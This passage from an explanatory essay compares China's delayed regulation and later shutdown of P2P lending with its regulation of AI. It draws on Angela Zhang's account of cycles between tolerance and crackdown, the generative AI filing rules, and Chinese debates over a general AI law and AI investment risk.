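| P2P lending, Britain | Zopa, 2005 | Consumer credit licence | 2014 | 9 years |
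| P2P lending, China | Paipaidai, 2007 | Ordinary company registration | 2016 | 9 years |

The waits for regulation were about equally long, so the length of the delay cannot explain why only Chinese P2P lending collapsed. Part of the explanation is the type of business, since a payment company holds money briefly and does not depend on strangers repaying loans. Custody of investors' money would have prevented P2P platforms from pooling it, but a platform that kept honest accounts and guaranteed its loans could still have gone bankrupt when borrowers defaulted.

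Regulators also gave the two industries different rules, introducing a licence for payment companies before any mass collapse and a filing system for P2P platforms while they were collapsing. Peng attributes this difference to the ban on new permits. The central bank had based its payment licence on State Council approval rather than a law, which became much harder to do after 2012. So the delay in regulating P2P lending came partly from a belief in letting new industries grow and partly from an unrelated campaign against red tape, which took away the regulators' best tool. Peng is also critical of early bans, citing equity crowdfunding, in which the public buys small stakes in companies online. China in effect prohibited it, and the industry failed to develop.

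The US Securities and Exchange Commission applied existing securities law to P2P lending and, after the financial crisis, set strict entry requirements. Prosper and Lending Club came to arrange 98% of the country's P2P loans.

The small number of firms may have mattered more than the exact rules. In a model by Yangguang Huang, who wrote the HKUST IEMS brief, and two colleagues, platforms have a stronger reason to offer guarantees when many of them compete for lenders, particularly if some lenders believe that any guarantee is safe. More platforms also make supervision harder and fraud easier. Disclosure rules help little if they don't cover every platform, because trusting lenders move to the ones left out. Huang advises regulators with limited capacity to make entry harder.

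This is a theoretical model, and China differed from the United States and Britain in other ways. About a third of Chinese adults had a credit score in 2014, compared with 89% of Americans, and American and British platforms had more institutional investors. The American and British markets also had problems despite regulation. A scandal over altered loan information at Lending Club in 2016 damaged investors' confidence. Li (2022) found in *Essays on the Economics of Peer-to-Peer Lending* that high-risk borrowers entered the British market after the government announced tax-free accounts for P2P lending, and lenders lost money.

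Ren and colleagues doubt that matching fees can ever support a large platform, and note that Lending Club moved into banking. Earlier rules might therefore have given China a much smaller P2P industry, perhaps one that shrank anyway, but lenders would have had far less money in it. The delay was harmful because almost anyone could open a platform before regulators acted, and by then there were thousands to inspect.

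### What the shutdown cost borrowers

Lenders lost money on P2P platforms, but Wang writes that the platforms also made borrowing cheaper for ordinary people. Before P2P lending, someone who wanted to borrow 200,000 or 300,000 yuan often paid more than 30% interest a year. The platforms at one point brought that below 15%. Banks rarely made such large, long-term loans without collateral, so Wang feared that the closure would push these borrowers back into the underground market.

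In *Consequences of China's 2018 Online Lending Regulation and the Promise of PolicyTech* (*Information Systems Research*, 2024), Liu, Li and Zheng used data on individuals' credit applications to study borrowers' credit scores and the kinds of lender people turned to. They found that the 2018 crackdown held back borrowers' economic prospects and did the most harm to disadvantaged people whom other lenders served poorly.

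The size of this harm is difficult to measure because lenders rushed to withdraw their money from the platforms in the same summer. Some borrowers would have lost access to credit even if the rules had stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested an alternative in which regulators use AI to predict each borrower's financial risk and keep only some of them from taking P2P loans. In their analysis, this preserved more opportunity for borrowers while containing credit risk. The approach is a sensible way to address people borrowing more than they can repay, but it would not have helped Ezubao's lenders, because nearly all the borrowers on that platform were invented.

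Demand for online credit continued after the platforms closed, and so did the problem of supervising it. Much of the business moved to companies that find borrowers for banks. Caixin's *China’s Online Lending Crackdown Accelerates Industry Shakeout* (2026) reports that since late 2025 regulators have capped borrowing costs in this market and tightened their oversight of banks' partnerships with online platforms. It describes earlier regulation of the market, which is worth several trillion yuan, as uneven.

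## How is the episode used in Chinese debates over AI rules?

Chinese writers on finance often treat P2P lending as a warning, but few people bring it up when arguing about AI. The two clearest examples in the AI debate date from 2019, when the authorities were still closing platforms, and they reach opposite conclusions.

### Regulate sooner, or leave the technology room?

In December 2019 the China Finance 40 Forum, a leading think tank, presented a report on "intelligent finance", financial products that use tools such as facial recognition and big-data analysis. The report found that the technology for supervising these products had largely fallen behind. Huang Yiping, an economist at Peking University, said that China should learn from P2P lending, where the rules had not come quickly enough (Reuters, 2019). Another adviser, Zhang Chenghui, wanted each financial regulator to appoint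 a chief technology officer, and wanted the government to bring the regulators' data platforms together so that officials could act on problems early.

Huang was talking only about AI in finance. He also doubted that P2P lending could have survived in China, explaining in Peking University's *Digital Finance* (2020) that lenders and borrowers had no good way to find out about each other. On that view, earlier rules would have kept the losses small without saving the industry.

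Gao Yandong, who directs an internet law centre at Zhejiang University, had argued nearly the reverse in the newspaper Global Times that July. His *让法律成数字经济发展动力* (2019; roughly, "Let the law drive the digital economy") lists illegal P2P fundraising, telecom fraud and online pornography as abuses that every country is cracking down on. But he separates such abuses from the technology behind them. He writes that the law should punish people who use an atomic bomb, not ban its invention. He complains that lawyers were already debating how to stop AI from surpassing humans when the industry had barely begun, and calls the fear of AI controlling people a false problem.

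Gao's main evidence is mobile payments. By 2017 China's market was 70 times the size of America's, and he thinks Alipay could hardly have done so well if regulators had demanded approvals from the start. But payment companies had needed a licence since 2010, so the market reached that size under the kind of rule he warns against.

His advice also assumes that officials can tell who the fraudsters are. Ezubao looked much like its competitors until police seized its records. One of the simplest protections against such a fraud is to make platforms keep lenders' money at a bank, and that rule has to be in place beforehand.

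AI and P2P lending had already overlapped slightly by then. Zhou (2017), in *Guarding Against Risks in AI-Based Investment*, reports that the authorities had outlawed some P2P platforms that used "so-called intelligent wealth management" to attract investors. AI was mostly a marketing claim in these cases.

A third possible lesson from the episode is that a government should avoid tolerating an industry for a long time and then suddenly shutting it down. Xu and colleagues make this argument about fintech. Liu and colleagues, who measured the harm to borrowers, describe the change in 2018 as a switch from an "all-in" policy to an "all-shutdown" one. Both works are about online finance, and applying the lesson to AI is only a possible reading of them. The South China Morning Post's *China’s blockchain development should learn from P2P lending mistakes, researcher warns* reports that a researcher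 extended the warning to blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind bitcoin, in the autumn of 2019, just after President Xi Jinping had endorsed it.

### Angela Zhang's cycle

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a similar swing from tolerance to crackdown and applies it to AI, but she bases it on the history of consumer technology companies such as Alibaba, not on P2P lending. In a 2024 interview with The Wire China, she attributed the swing to how Chinese officials answer to their superiors. While the leadership favours an industry, an agency that regulates it strictly risks contradicting the leadership. Once the leadership launches a campaign against the industry, an agency that holds back looks disloyal and may lose powers to rival agencies. Few courts or companies push back in either case, so regulators do too little and then too much. They then ease off because they have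 frightened investors.

For consumer technology, the lenient years lasted from the early 2010s to late 2020, and the crackdown until 2022. P2P lending fits the first two stages of this cycle but not the third, a return to leniency, because no platforms were left by then. Zhang's account may also help explain why the banking regulator did not issue rules for P2P lending as soon as it identified the dangers. In her model, an agency can know about a danger and still wait if acting would go against what the leadership wants.

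In the same interview she placed AI "at the very beginning of the cycle". She expected regulators to protect large AI companies, while individuals who made deepfakes might face prosecution. She also thought that memories of the last crackdown had made officials more hesitant. When the gaming regulator published draft rules in December 2023, the market reacted so badly that other agencies became extremely cautious. If she is right, a harsh closure can delay the rules for the next industry, an effect that Xu and colleagues do not count.

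### The AI rules so far

China has been regulating AI in the meantime. Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the rules from late 2021, when the government issued regulations on recommendation algorithms. Rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023. That April, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI. The final version took effect on 15 August. Providers must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator before launching a generative AI service that can influence public opinion.

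The final measures were much softer than the draft. Companies had complained, and Zhang thinks that the ministries responsible for growth won the argument. The measures cover only services offered to the public, which leaves out research, internal tools and products for other businesses. Two weeks after they took effect, the regulator approved the first 11 companies. By January 2024 Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and about 40 of them had approval. Lawyers told Zhang that the process had become easier since late 2023 and that many companies now only had to register their assessments with a local office of the regulator.

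Nearly 800 models had completed this filing by spring 2026, according to Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). By then, the Cyberspace Administration and other departments had also issued interim measures for "anthropomorphic" services, in which AI interacts with people in a human-like way.

By mid-2026 China still had no general AI law. The State Council had included one in its 2023 legislative plan, and experts at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model text that year. Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法* (on China's AI legislation), writes that the country has committed to more research on such a law and will then draft it. Xi told the 2026 World AI Conference that China gives equal weight to development and security and keeps improving its AI laws and policies, as quoted in People's Daily's *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*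 (2026).

### The dispute over a general law

In the interview published by Fudan University, Yao Xu, an AI governance researcher there, argues against "a comprehensive, all-encompassing law". Yao says AI changes so quickly that such a law could soon be out of date, and cites the European Union's AI Act as one that will be very hard to adjust. Yao recommends that China instead revise its existing rules often and in small steps. Yao does not want less regulation, because companies also learn from clear limits what they are free to do.

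Sun, a law professor at Zhejiang University, wants an AI law but thinks that "risk anxiety" should not drive it. He writes that people often imagine bias, job losses, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together, which is much less likely than any one of them. He would set the rules for each use by comparing what a system can do with how well it can judge and explain, and with what the task requires. Entertainment could then get light rules, while in finance he puts audits, fair procedures and protection against discrimination ahead of efficiency.

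*如何监管AI？* (2026; roughly, "How should AI be regulated?"), an editorial by the financial news outlet Yicai, is more sceptical of regulation. It argues that nobody can work out the probabilities of risks from a technology that does not exist yet, and that if developers cannot measure the danger, an outside regulator with less information is unlikely to do better. It favours relying mostly on the industry's self-discipline.

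Liu Yuanchun, president of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, thinks AI governance has to start much earlier. Jin Yezi (2026), in *为什么说AI治理的关口必须前移* (roughly, "Why AI governance must start earlier"), reports that he calls AI a "super technology" whose effects on growth, jobs and inequality will not follow the usual path. He does not think society can count on a soft landing happening on its own. He pointed to an open letter in which nearly 200 researchers and entrepreneurs, including 16 Nobel laureates, asked governments to prepare.

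None of these four argues from P2P lending, but its history bears on what they say. Yao remarks that with most new things, people understand the problems after ten years or so and then put up little resistance to a law. Regulators took about that long to issue binding rules for P2P lending, and by then most platforms were in breach of them. Regulators did write those rules in steps, but that was not the problem, because a single comprehensive law could have come just as late and they could have enforced it just as poorly.

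Yicai's objection is stronger for AI than it would have been for P2P lending. Officials recognised the dangers of P2P lending, which were old ones in banking, but people still disagree about the main danger of advanced AI.

### How far does the comparison hold?

China moved much faster to regulate AI than it had with P2P lending. Its measures on generative AI took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, when the country had perhaps 80 large models. By the time the P2P rules came in, there were more than 2,000 platforms. AI filing has also gone far more smoothly than the registration of P2P platforms did.

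But early rules help only if they deal with the main danger. Zhang found that the security assessments for AI concentrated on controlling information and neglected most other aspects of safety. In P2P lending, this would have been like strictly checking the wording of adverts while nobody looked at where the lenders' money went. The number of filed models shows that developers can pass the checks, but not whether the checks address the main danger. Yao thinks it is worth discussing whether the filing method needs reform.

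The harms also differ. P2P lenders lost money they were owed, and their panic spread the losses, whereas discrimination, false information and job losses caused by AI do not spread through a run.

Harm from AI can be harder for a regulator to detect than unpaid debts. P2P lenders noticed their losses and complained, but someone who misses out on a job because of a biased model may never find out. Zhang expects the Chinese government to act decisively once a danger from AI is plain, but fears that by then it could be too late to reverse the harm.

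AI could also leave ordinary debts behind. Yicai put investment in the sector at more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. That October, Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of the central bank, called for contingency plans in case failed AI investments cause financial trouble, according to Yicai's *为AI投资搭建好应对风险的制度矩阵* (2026, on preparing for the risks of AI investment). He also warned against relying too much on administrative measures and said he preferred to let prices adjust. In International Finance News's *警惕AI泡沫风险，加强事先、事中、事后监管* (2026, roughly "Beware of an AI bubble"), the economist Cheng Enfu said banks should support the industry only if they fully understand it.

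Yicai quotes a complaint that most industrial investment funds want their money back after six years with 8% interest, before the technology companies they invest in have matured. If that is 8% a year, a company that took 100 million yuan on these terms would owe at least 148 million. This is a mild form of maturity mismatch, because the company may have nothing to sell yet when the money is due. Still, an investment fund can bear a loss better than most of the people who lent through P2P platforms.

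Financial regulators seem to be the most cautious about AI. In 2026 the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued guidance on using AI safely in banking and insurance, covering governance, development, data and risk control (Guangming Daily, *金融人工智能如何释放潜能又守住底线*, 2026). At a forum in Beijing that October, three financial authorities all discussed AI's risks before turning to support for it (Wang Yu, *规则先行，“AI+金融”才能行稳* [roughly, "Rules first"], 2026).

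Lin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in China*, uses interviews with regulators and bankers to argue for rules that vary with risk and adapt as the technology changes. Huang Yiping (2025), in *Financial Regulation in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes algorithm audits and "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision. He describes Chinese finance as having "extensive regulation, weak supervision", a description that would also fit P2P lending after 2016.

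### A race that rules out closure

China is very unlikely to shut down its AI industry as it did P2P lending. Yicai's editorial on regulation calls the country a strategic player on a par with the United States, and Zhang lists the rivalry between the two among the reasons for light regulation. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, whereas it had no comparable stake in P2P platforms.

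This difference strengthens the case for early rules. Officials waited too long to regulate P2P lending but could still shut it down, an option they don't have with AI. They also can't easily take back a model that its developer has released openly because, as Yao points out, anyone can download it and use it as they like.

Chinese regulators can still close parts of the AI industry. In 2023 Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Companion chatbots probably matter less to the AI race than the most advanced models do, so regulators could still tolerate them for a long time and then suddenly ban them.

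### Growth, divided oversight and local promotion

Building a large model takes far more money than opening a P2P platform did, which should keep the number of developers manageable. But Yao notes that most legal responsibility for AI falls on the companies that build products with the models, and a small firm can start from a free, downloaded model. The number of these companies could grow as fast as the number of P2P platforms did.

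Publicity may speed this up. In an earlier study of nearly 20 million articles, Wang Jingyi found that more coverage and more favourable coverage both increased lending on P2P platforms. Unlike in the stock market, the effect did not reverse over time.

Wang Guangxian, a senior judicial official in Shanghai, complained that the central bank, the police and local inspectors each looked after their own part of P2P lending. "But in terms of the system itself, no one's in charge," he said in Caixin Global's *P2P Crisis Highlights Need for Regulatory Rethink, Advisers Say* (2019). Generative AI has had a lead regulator since the first draft rules, but seven government bodies issued the final measures. Zhang distinguishes the Cyberspace Administration, which mainly wants to control information, from the ministries for industry, science and planning, which want growth. Unlike P2P lending in its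 early years, AI has several agencies that want to govern it, but it is less clear which would take charge of a danger unrelated to content.

Local governments are promoting AI much as they once promoted internet finance. In May 2023 Beijing, then home to 38 of the country's 70 or so large language models, introduced the first provincial-level policy to develop generative AI. Shenzhen and Shanghai had already passed AI regulations that require advance assessment of high-risk applications. Neither city said how to decide which applications are high-risk, and Zhang thinks such provisions are often formalities.

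Cities do not control the whole process, because the main AI filing rules are national. P2P lending lacked this safeguard in its early years. How well it works depends on how much of the checking the regulator leaves to its local offices, since P2P registration stalled at local offices too.
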